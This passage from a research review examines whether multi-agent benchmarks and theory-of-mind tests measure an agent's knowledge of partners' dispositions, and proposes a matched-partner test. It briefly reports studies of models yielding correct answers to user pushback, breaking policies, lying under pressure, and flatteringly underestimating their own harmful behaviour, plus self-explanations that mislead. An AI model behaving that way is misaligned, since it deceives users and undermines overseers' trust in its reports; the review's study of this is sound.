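They argue that the models aren't just memorising solutions for specific scenarios, because the better ones score above 13 with the minimal prompt and can play with different numbers of teammates. That is reasonable evidence that the models haven't memorised particular games, but they may still rely on memorised conventions. The same convention can work with two players or five, and the training data may have included Hanabi strategy. The fuller prompt also gives every player the same strategic advice. Since all the players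 run on the same model, each can interpret a hint by considering when it would have given that hint itself.

The study includes one test with mixed teams, in which a single Grok-3-mini played with one to four copies of o4-mini. When the models kept their own notes, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points in self-play and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between. Ramesh and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that language models play better with unfamiliar partners than earlier Hanabi agents, whose scores fell sharply in such teams.

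Grok-3-mini may have helped because it made better decisions on its own turns, regardless of how well it understood o4-mini. A separate check partly supports this. When the researchers had o4-mini rate how accurately both models had tracked the game, it gave Grok-3-mini 0.459 out of 1 and itself 0.252. We would learn more about dispositions by checking whether Grok-3-mini read the same hint differently when it came from o4-mini than when it came from a copy of itself.

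Ramesh and colleagues also tried having a model reason explicitly about its teammates. Several copies of the model advised a final copy on each move, and one adviser had to infer the teammates' intentions from their earlier actions. In two-player games, this adviser's speculation made the results erratic, with 23 points in one game and fewer than 10 in a few others, so the researchers dropped it. Thinking more about their partners was not enough to make these models reliable partners, and the household agents likewise did worse when told to predict each other.

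### Villages, mediators and word games

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which players' interests partly conflict, unlike in Hanabi, where all players want the same score. Agents used ordinary language to haggle over fruit, choose a pub with friends, decide whether to strike, and negotiate an alliance between villages. Twenty-five teams wrote code to guide an agent, and every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B.

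The organisers tested the agents in 14 secret scenarios, with partners the teams had not seen. In *visitor* mode, one copy of the agent joined a group of mostly other players. In *resident* mode, copies of the agent formed the majority. The average score was 0.426, where 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents clearly did better than a baseline called the "rational agent".

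Agents in this contest face new partners and new scenarios at the same time, so a low score doesn't show which of them caused the difficulty. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the public scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their code to those scenarios. The small model also sometimes failed to produce anything relevant to the task.

An agent might also do well without telling its partners apart. Smith and colleagues designed most scenarios so that agents succeed by finding opportunities for mutual gain, and an agent that always tries to cooperate will often find them. That agent should fail with the uncooperative groups they also included, but the overall ranking combines results from both kinds of scenario. They also drew on partner types such as altruists and conditional cooperators, which may differ only in how they respond to a broken promise. These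 types would be useful for a sharper test, but the contest did not score whether agents recognised that difference.

Persuasion was the ability that most distinguished the best agents from the baseline, according to a statistical model of their results. This may indicate some knowledge of partners' dispositions, because choosing between two arguments requires some idea of how the listener would respond to each. But an agent could also use one good argument on everybody. The researchers inferred the ability from success in scenarios they had labelled as needing persuasion, and did not ask agents to predict anyone's response.

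*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six language models in every combination and had them play four games in which selfish choices leave everyone worse off. In the unmodified games, the models always defected. In other versions, they could repeat the game, see new partners' past behaviour, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that moved payments between them. Mediation and contracts produced the most cooperation among capable models.

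Those may also be the arrangements in which an agent needs to know least about its partner. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player nothing. Suppose a mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision, and to defect for anyone who does so alone. An agent's payoffs are then:

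| Agent's choice | Partner uses mediator | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses mediator | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defects | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperates | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Using the mediator is never worse than either alternative. The agent has to understand what the mediator would do in each case, which Tewolde and colleagues tell it in advance, but it can ignore its partner's dispositions. A contract can have the same effect by transferring 1.5 points from each defector to the other player. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does, but the agent still needs the partner to accept the contract.

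The other two arrangements give an agent more reason to think about its partner. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied, as we would expect if models relied on habits that not everyone shared. When players can see a new partner's past moves, they may learn how that partner treated someone who defected. An agent could use this to predict how the partner would respond if the agent defected. But an agent could often do well enough without making that prediction, by following a rule such as "cooperate with anyone who usually cooperates", and CoopEval's main scores measure payoffs, not what the agent expected.

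*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports a contest in which 944 agents from 76 teams played four text games. One of them, Codenames, has much in common with Hanabi. A player gives a one-word clue so that a teammate can pick out the right words from a board. To choose between the clues "river" and "money", she has to compare what her teammate would guess after each, though he will hear only one. A language model paired with another might do well by choosing clues that it would interpret correctly itself, since models trained on similar text probably make similar associations.

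In the other games, agents can manage with less knowledge of other players' dispositions. In Colonel Blotto, two opponents divide troops between battlefields, and a player who randomises well can break even on average against anyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat can do well without predicting anything, at least with two players, though the contest used three. The last game, Secret Mafia, requires players to deceive each other or detect deception, but a small group of models made an unusually large number of errors. Because the contest rated agents by their game results, an agent could rise in the Secret Mafia rankings just by surviving while others broke the rules. *MINDGAMES* identifies this problem and finds that errors also affected the Codenames rankings, though less seriously.

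Judged by whether an agent could do well without knowing its partner's dispositions, the evaluations compare as follows:

| Evaluation | What varies | What earns the score | Does it isolate dispositions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues | Partner, and the states that partner brings about | Delivered soups | No. Unfamiliar states explain much of the failure |
| Hidden recipes, Gessler and colleagues | Partner, with changing recipes | Correct dishes, less penalties | Partly. Signals depend on them, but agents can use trial and error or, in some kitchens, a button |
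| Many kitchens, Jha and colleagues | Partner and kitchen | Delivered soups, and people's ratings in a separate study | No. General skill and avoiding collisions may be enough |
| Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues | Deal, prompt and number of players; partner in one comparison | Points out of 25 | Partly. Hints depend on them, but a shared convention can replace them |
| Concordia, Smith and colleagues | Partners and scenario together | Individual results, converted into rankings | No. A generally cooperative agent can often do well |
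| CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues | Partner, game and arrangement for cooperating | Payoffs, and rankings based on them | No. Some arrangements make the partner's dispositions irrelevant |
| *MINDGAMES* | Players and game | Ratings based on game results | No. Codenames involves them, but the ratings also reflect shared associations and rule-breaking |

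## Do theory-of-mind and prediction tests examine knowledge of dispositions?

Researchers can find out what an agent knows by asking it questions, instead of inferring this from its score in a game. In most theory-of-mind tests for language models, the model reads a short story or the record of a game, then answers a question about what somebody believes or will do next.

The standard story in theory-of-mind tests comes from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The model is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer, it has to keep track of what Sally has seen and use that to predict her next action. This question is about the situation in the story, whereas asking where Sally would have looked if she had watched Anne through the window is about a different situation.

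### What Mary knows and what she does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested language models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether this was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gets 50%. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

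| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Several models did much worse than guessing on the last question, because they judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, which the neighbour couldn't see.

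The models often had the information they needed. When Gu and colleagues put a model's own answer to the first question into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judgement. The reminder helped GPT-4o less with judgement, raising its score to only 42.2%.

High scores in the first column can overstate a model's ability, because the main character never knows the important fact and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A tendency to answer "no" might explain why Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on this question while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%.

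Gu and colleagues based each wrong answer on what the character would do in a different situation. They had language models write what Mary would probably do if she somehow knew about the mould, and human annotators checked it. "Report the mouldy chips" is therefore the right answer to a counterfactual question that the test doesn't include. A model that wrongly chooses it may have inferred what Mary would do if she knew, or may just associate mould with complaints.

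Even if researchers did ask the counterfactual question, it would test knowledge of people in general, because we know only that Mary is buying chips, and almost anyone would report the mould. A cook who needs to know whether her partner is Ben or Carl has the harder problem of working out how one particular person differs from others.

Some tests described as counterfactual don't involve predictions about another situation either. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on stories with small changes, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", that reversed the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 14% to 17% for models trained to imitate example answers, and by 5% to 8% for models trained by reinforcement learning. This is a good test of whether a model's answers take the relevant words into account. But each altered story gives the model a new set of facts, and the model never has to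 predict what a character would do in circumstances that, according to the story, didn't occur.

### Predicting well and responding badly

A model can also predict its partner correctly and then choose the wrong action itself. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behaviour rationally to that agent. They measure the first by the percentage of correct predictions and the second by *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not playing the best policy against its partner. Over T rounds, the average regret is

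(1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is what the best policy would have earned.

Their first experiment was 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent that always plays Paper against Rock earns 1 point a round, while one that plays at random averages 0, so playing at random has a regret of 1. Riemer and colleagues also calculated what each model's regret would have been if it had always chosen the best response to its own predictions:

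| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Llama 2 70B nearly always predicted its partner's action correctly, yet played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. The prompts for predicting and acting were separate, so a model may have chosen its move without taking its partner into account. But a large gap between prediction and play remained even when Mixtral received its own prediction before it moved. Those predictions were 92% correct, and following them would have given a regret of 0.12, but its actual regret was 0.64. That was better than the 0.88 when the researchers simply posed each move as a question, though no better than the 0.54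 in the table.

Riemer and colleagues then told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do. Its regret was still 0.24 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, compared with 0.08 for the simple program, which had to find this out by playing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model's regret was 0.84 and the program's was 0.09. Telling the model to maximise its reward reduced its regret only to 0.77, but also removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced it to 0.24. The model seems to have had trouble combining the payoffs with a long record of earlier rounds.

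Ignorance of the partner's dispositions can't explain these mistakes. A partner that always plays Rock does the same thing in every situation, so there is nothing else to learn about its policy. An agent that knows its partner will play Rock and still plays Scissors has failed to use what it knows. Similarly, Ana may know that Ben is about to tip his onions into the pan and still put her fish in it.

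The two problems are harder to separate when the partner responds to what the agent does. Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 against tit-for-tat-style partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves but scored 4.79 points a round less than the best policy, while the simple program scored only 0.25 less. If both players have been defecting, an agent can correctly predict that a tit-for-tat partner will defect again without realising that the partner would start to cooperate if the agent did. So we can't tell from the percentage of correct predictions whether the model misunderstood its partner's disposition or understood it and chose badly anyway.

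With the simpler partners, by contrast, the same model played better than it predicted. Its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors was 0.07, slightly lower than the simple program's, but it correctly predicted only 63.7% of its partner's moves. It would have done much worse if it had followed its predictions. It may have played well by repeating whichever moves had won.

Riemer and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether a game requires agents to adapt. They draw two partners at random, find the best policy for the first, and calculate the regret from using it with the second. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, Paper is the best response to a partner that always plays Rock. It has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, or 1 on average. This measure identifies games in which it matters who the partner is, but it doesn't distinguish those in which the partners differ only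 in situations that don't usually arise. The kitchen with Ben and Carl also gets a positive value, an average of 2.5 soups for a single shift, though the two men behave identically as long as Ana chops.

The models in those experiments were all fairly old by 2026. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on conversations from counselling and persuasion. Most models could usually identify what a speaker believed, wanted or felt. In a second task, the models received only a description of the speaker's mental state and had to choose which of four continuations followed. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. An expert answered all 20 items in a sample correctly.

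Yadav and colleagues call this second task a test of functional theory of mind, but under the definitions above it still tests literal theory of mind, since the model predicts what people will say and doesn't have to respond to them. The task also covers only how the conversation actually continued, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro could predict how the same client would have responded to a less patient counsellor.

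### Questions about partners in games

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) combined games with questions about them. Language-model agents played Hanabi, Overcooked and two games set in a maze of rooms. In Collab Capture, two agents chase a thief, and in Collab Escape, they repair generators while trying to avoid a killer.

GPT-4-turbo played Overcooked at least as well as agents trained for it in three of five kitchens. In Hanabi, it averaged 13.3 points, compared with about 24 for trained agents. Agashe and colleagues attribute the Hanabi gap partly to the need to consider a partner's beliefs and intentions, and partly to how little room the game leaves for mistakes.

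Their own experiments suggest that the mistakes mattered more. GPT-4-turbo averaged 4.3 points when it only chose moves, 10.3 when it also checked that each move was legal and wouldn't end the game, and 13.3 when it also interpreted its partner's last move. Thinking about the partner thus helped, unlike in the household experiment, where agents did worse when they had to predict each other. But it added only half as many points as checking the moves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) likewise points out that Hanabi requires strong planning, which makes it difficult to test coordination separately.

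To test what the models understood, Agashe and colleagues chose 66 situations from the games and wrote three questions about each. One question tests whether a model understands the state of the game, another tests its theory of mind, and the third asks for the best next action. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game correctly, but no model reached 40% on the questions about the next action.

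In every game except Hanabi, the theory-of-mind question is what the partner intends to do next. This is next-action prediction, and the partner may already be carrying out the action. Hanabi has two main kinds of question. One is about what the player can infer from her partner's last move. In principle, she has to consider what he would have done if she had held other cards. But in the example that Agashe and colleagues print, she can answer without thinking about her partner, because she already knows that her last card is the white 5 and the game state shows that the white 5 can be played next.

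The other kind of Hanabi question comes closer to testing knowledge of dispositions. Alice has to choose the hint that will make Bob play a card, so she has to compare how he would respond to several hints, though she will give only one. In the printed example, nobody has played a card yet. Bob holds a white 1, a white 4 and three cards of other colours, none of them a 1. If Alice points out his 1, he can work out that it is safe to play, because every pile starts with a 1. If she points out his white cards, he won't know which to play. Anyone who understands the rules would respond in the same way, so Alice doesn't need to know anything about Bob in particular.

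One question about the state of the game in Collab Escape is hypothetical. The model must say whether Bob would be in a position to escape if Alice repaired a generator, but it doesn't have to predict whether he would run for the exit or come back for Alice. None of the question types that Agashe and colleagues describe requires a model to predict how two partners would behave differently in a situation that hasn't occurred.

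### Asking what a model would do

Researchers have asked more direct hypothetical questions about language models, since they can check the answers by putting the model in the situation. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the response it would give, such as whether it would favour short-term or long-term gains, or what its second character would be. They then gave the model the prompt alone and compared its prediction with its actual response.

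Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour until Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of it. On new sets of questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour, and it was 17 percentage points less accurate than Llama 70B was about itself. Binder and colleagues conclude that a model can have access to facts about itself that another model can't learn by studying its behaviour.

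If they are right, asking a partner what it would do could be more informative than watching it. But later research has challenged this conclusion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models are better at predicting any model that resembles them, and each simply resembles itself most. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though the models in another pair had some advantage in explaining their own.

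Binder and colleagues' trained models had trouble predicting their own longer responses, such as stories, and their training didn't make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves. A model's tendency to produce a particular second character in a response is a disposition in the sense used here, but knowing it doesn't help with a shared task such as cooking dinner.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested more useful predictions, and newer models. They used nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, breaking a policy, or lying under pressure. Each evaluation has many conditions. For example, the user might object to an answer about chemistry or about law. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, and then correlated this with various predictions. A correlation of 1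 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour. The averages were:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown how it behaved in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
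| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

An agent would therefore learn almost nothing by asking its partner what it would do. The answer might also flatter the partner, since models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were better than smaller models at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at describing themselves.

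The test in the third row is the closest to learning a partner's dispositions, because Claude Sonnet 4 saw how a model had behaved in some conditions and predicted how it would behave in others. Its predictions were somewhat better than the model's predictions of its own behaviour, but much worse than simply assuming that the model would behave like other models. That assumption works when models are much alike. In one evaluation of whether agents break policies, other models' behaviour did not help predict a model's behaviour (a correlation of −0.09), so knowing the particular model should have mattered most there. Yet Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the model's own record were no better (−0.12). A newer model might have done better, but Blandfort and Pawar used only Claude Sonnet 4 as the predictor.

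*Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to predict a person's choices in one psychological task from what the same person did in a different task. The model has to infer something about the person that carries over to a new situation. Researchers can check the prediction because the person did both tasks.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) changes a simulated agent's beliefs or desires and compares the goal the agent then pursues with the goal a partner model predicted. Changing a belief is like asking what Ben would do if he thought the oil was on fire. Changing a desire is less like asking about Ben, because if he wanted different things he would in effect be a different partner.

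Another approach is to reward a model for making itself easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question and explains its reasoning, and a second model uses the explanation to predict how the first would answer an altered question, for example one that leaves out a piece of evidence or a hint. This tests whether one model can learn another's dispositions from its explanation, but the second model doesn't have to act on its prediction.

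### Do correct answers show what guides an agent?

One objection to all of these tests is that an agent may answer correctly without acting on the answer. Riemer and colleagues' results support this objection, since their models predicted Rock but failed to play Paper. Likewise, an agent might tell us that Carl would throw water on burning oil, and then leave a full jug next to him at the stove. To find out whether an agent can be trusted to cook with Carl, we should watch what it does while they cook, including where it puts the jug.

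But if the agent does move the jug, we still don't know why. It may have considered what Carl would do, or it may always clear the worktop. Riemer and colleagues think this matters little in practice as long as the agent adapts well, whether or not it has an explicit model of its partner. That is reasonable if we care only about the partners and situations in the test, but the reason matters when we want to know how the agent will behave elsewhere. Suppose two agents always play Paper against Rock, one because it expects Rock and the other because Paper keeps winning. If we announce that the rules are now reversed, so that Scissors beats Rock and Rock beats Paper, the first can switch to Scissors immediately, while the second will probably keep playing Paper until it has lost a few rounds.

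Asking the agent to explain its move won't settle the matter because, as Riemer and colleagues note, language models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached a decision.

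## How could an evaluation isolate knowledge of dispositions?

An evaluation needs to examine both what an agent predicts and what it does, because an agent may predict its partner correctly but act badly, or act well out of habit. It should also use a situation in which the partner's recent behaviour gives no clue to what it will do next. The test proposed here combines parts of existing experiments to meet these requirements. It is not an existing benchmark, so nobody knows yet how well current agents would do on it.

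### A test with matched partners

Suppose Ana is the agent under test. The evaluator writes programs for two matched partners, Ben and Carl, who both cook reliably while she chops. If she goes to the stove, Ben moves to the chopping board, but Carl stays where he is. The evaluator pairs Ana with one of them and shows her the same record of the past month in either case.

She also receives one older piece of evidence, which does depend on the partner. It could concern his earlier behaviour, a rule he has stated or his abilities:

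| Evidence | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier behaviour | Left the stove to wash up when the kitchen porter was ill | Went on stirring while the plates piled up |
| Stated rule | "I go wherever nobody is working" | "I stay at my station until the shift ends" |
| Known ability | Can cook and chop | Can cook, but has hurt his wrist and can't use a knife |

The evaluator then asks Ana what her partner would do if she went to the stove. In a separate run from the same starting point, the evaluator asks nothing, and Ana chooses where to work. The runs are separate because the question might make her consider something she would otherwise have ignored.

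Ana's better choice has to depend on how her partner would respond. Suppose chopping as usual makes 6 soups, while going to the stove to try to change places makes 12 with Ben and none with Carl. An agent that thought the two men equally likely to be its partner would expect 6 soups either way and have no reason to prefer one station. In half of the items, the evaluator could also reverse the conditions, so that going to the stove makes more soup only if the partner stays there too, perhaps because the dish needs two people. Otherwise Ana could do well by going to the stove whenever her partner sounds helpful.

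Finally, the evaluator puts Ana at the stove, whatever she chose, and records what her partner does. Otherwise, the evaluator couldn't check her prediction if she had decided to chop. This step would also reveal a mistake in a partner's program, or a partner that doesn't follow its own stated rule.

### Ruling out other explanations

Suppose that Ana ignores the older evidence and answers "he would move" with probability *q*. Ben and Carl have the same recent record, so *q* is the same for both. If she is equally likely to have either partner, her expected accuracy is

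½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

An agent that uses only recent behaviour therefore gets 50%, however well it understands that behaviour. But if everything Ana saw were the same for both men, no agent could do better, so the evaluator has to give her a fair basis for telling them apart.

The story about the plates may not be fair, because a cook who leaves the stove to wash up might still refuse to give it up to someone else. The evaluator could check by having people answer the same questions, or could first let Ana observe other partners and learn how washing up relates to giving up the stove. If 90% of the partners who washed up also moved to the board, and 90% of those who didn't wash up stayed at the stove, the best possible score from this evidence would be 90%. The evidence would be too helpful if Carl said "I'll stay at the stove even if you come over", because Ana would only have to repeat it.

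To rule out projection, the evaluator can put Ana in her partner's place and record what she does there. If she moves to the board, she could correctly predict that Ben will too just by assuming that he is like her. Her accuracy with partners who would act differently from her is more informative, because an agent that always projects would get 0% with them. The evaluator should report that accuracy separately.

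The evaluator should also ask what the partner will do next on an ordinary shift, and score the answers separately. An agent that gets nearly 100% on these questions and 50% on the others can predict actions but hasn't shown that it knows dispositions. Another question could check whether Ana remembers what her partner did about the plates. Some agents may fail because they can't use the record at all. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports that standard transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, could not infer partners' policies from a history of play in OvercookedV2.

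If Ana predicts correctly but chooses the wrong station, she may not know how to use her prediction. The evaluator can test this by telling her what her partner would do and letting her choose again. If she still chooses wrongly, better knowledge of her partner wouldn't have helped. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) addresses this kind of gap between prediction and action with a separate program that infers what a teammate is currently doing and interrupts the language model's plan when necessary.

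Small samples could easily mislead. With *n* independent items, the standard error of a guessing agent's score is √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 items. A score of 55% would then be only one standard error above chance. If an agent's true accuracy was 60%, the test would need about 200 items to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A hundred versions of the story about the plates would not be independent, so the evaluator needs many different kitchens and habits, and Ana should meet only one partner from each pair.

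### Unusual partners in Overcooked

Researchers have already built tests around particular kinds of partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of *unit tests* from software engineering, where programmers check how a program handles specific cases that might break it. They put agents into Overcooked situations in which a person could easily see what to do, and checked whether the agents did it within a time limit. There were ten kinds of test in three categories:

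| What the test varies | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State of the kitchen | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Deliver it |
| Partner | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Get out of the way |
| Partner, with memory needed | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |

Knott and colleagues scored agents by their proportion of successes over 50 runs. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. To check that the tests were reasonable, they tried an agent that followed a hand-designed planning procedure. It scored 86% on the tests of unusual kitchens, 95% on the tests of partners and 75% on those supposed to require memory.

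The 75% is surprising because the planning agent had almost no memory. It moved at random when it noticed that it had been stuck for a while. An agent can apparently pass most of these tests without working out what kind of partner it has, perhaps because taking over a job is often sensible whatever the partner is like. With matched partners, the present situation is the same and only the older evidence differs, so an agent without that evidence would get 50%.

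Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which the correct response was ambiguous. In one, the partner is holding nothing, and the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a plate, depending on how the partner likes to play. Discarding these situations was reasonable for a test of general competence, but a test of dispositions needs them, along with evidence about which partner the agent has.

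The unit tests also revealed differences that average rewards did not. Agents that began some of their training from states taken from games between people did better on the tests, but their average reward with a set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Evaluating the agents with real people was impractical because people's behaviour varied so much that Knott and colleagues would have needed very large samples.

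Later work concentrated on partners with strong preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) used scripted partners only for testing, including one that kept putting tomatoes in the pot. In one kitchen, the paper's new training method scored ten times as much with this partner as the other methods. An agent can do well on this test without predicting behaviour it has never seen, because a partner that likes tomatoes soon shows it.

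*ZSC-Eval* (2023) generates partners with different preferences and selects those for which the best responses differ most. It then measures how close an agent comes to the best response to each partner. To do well, the agent needs to know which partner it has, but it may be able to tell easily by watching. A matched-partner test would need partners that call for different responses but have behaved alike so far.

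### Predicting a model from its explanations

Research on whether a language model's explanations help people predict its behaviour comes closest to the version of the test with stated rules. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) studies the *counterfactual simulatability* of explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers then ask the model about penguins to check the reader's prediction. An explanation's *precision* is the proportion of such questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer.

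On yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 77% to 84%. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), so an evaluator can't choose fair evidence by asking whether it sounds convincing.

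Chen and colleagues left out questions when the explanation gave readers no basis for predicting the model's answer. For example, "omnivores can eat meat" doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will say that pigs can use chopsticks. But readers didn't always agree about which answers were predictable. After reading an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and people, some thought they could predict whether the model would say that turtles outlive sharks, while others thought they would first need to know what lifespans it would give for each animal.

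Precision alone doesn't show how much readers learned from the explanation, because they might have made the same prediction without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had five language models predict how 18 models, including some of the five, would answer, both with and without an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

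(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% achieves 0.06/0.20 = 30% of the maximum possible improvement. Most of the 7,000 test questions were about a described person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Each question differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, on average by 11% to 37% of the maximum, depending on the model.

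In another experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The two models are a little like matched partners, because they behaved alike in the one case the predictor has seen. The improvement fell from 35.9% to 31.7% of the maximum for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

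But most of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a different model. The predictors may have learned from the explanations mainly how language models usually reason about heart disease or employees, and only a little about the particular model. The comparison also included questions that both models would have answered the same way, and on those it matters much less whose explanation the predictor reads. Using only questions on which the two models disagree would make the experiment much more like a matched-partner test.

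Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. If Carl's stated rule were no more reliable than this, Ana could reason correctly from it and still be wrong about him. The evaluator therefore has to compare partners' stated rules with what they do.

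People may also become more confident without learning much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. An agent that becomes more confident but no more accurate may take risks it would otherwise avoid, so Ana should give a probability as well as an answer in the matched-partner test.

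### Choosing the new situation

The results also depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. When they changed only a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time even without an explanation, so an explanation could add little. When they reversed an assumption behind the question, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. An evaluator could make the same agent look good or bad by choosing different situations.

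If a situation is too unfamiliar, the test may measure something other than knowledge of the partner. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether this model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, you also need to know what weight it would give for a dollar bill. Similarly, a question about a gas leak might test what Ana knows about gas.

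The evaluator could search for suitable situations automatically. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes a method for showing people how two agents differ. One agent plays a game, and at each step the software checks what the other would have done. When they disagree, the other agent follows its own policy for a few steps before the software returns it to the point of disagreement. The method ranks disagreements by how differently the two agents' paths turn out, so a disagreement about which side to overtake a car on ranks low if both agents soon reach the same position.

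If Ben and Carl took turns cooking while Ana chopped as usual, this method would find no disagreements. The evaluator would have to start it from unusual situations, including ones that Ana could bring about. The method also requires access to both policies and to each agent's estimate of how good different outcomes are, which is practical for simulated partners but not for people.

Selecting situations in which partners differ makes the test more sensitive, but the score doesn't show how often an agent would misjudge its partners in everyday use, or how much harm this would do. The evaluator would also need to know how often such situations arise and how harmful each mistake would be.

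### Partners that vary

So far, Ben has always moved to the board. If he moves only 80% of the time and Carl 20%, even an agent that knows both probabilities will be right about a single recorded response only 80% of the time. The evaluator should therefore repeat the situation many times and compare Ana's stated probability with the observed frequency. If she says *q* and her partner moves with probability *p*, the average squared error of her forecast is

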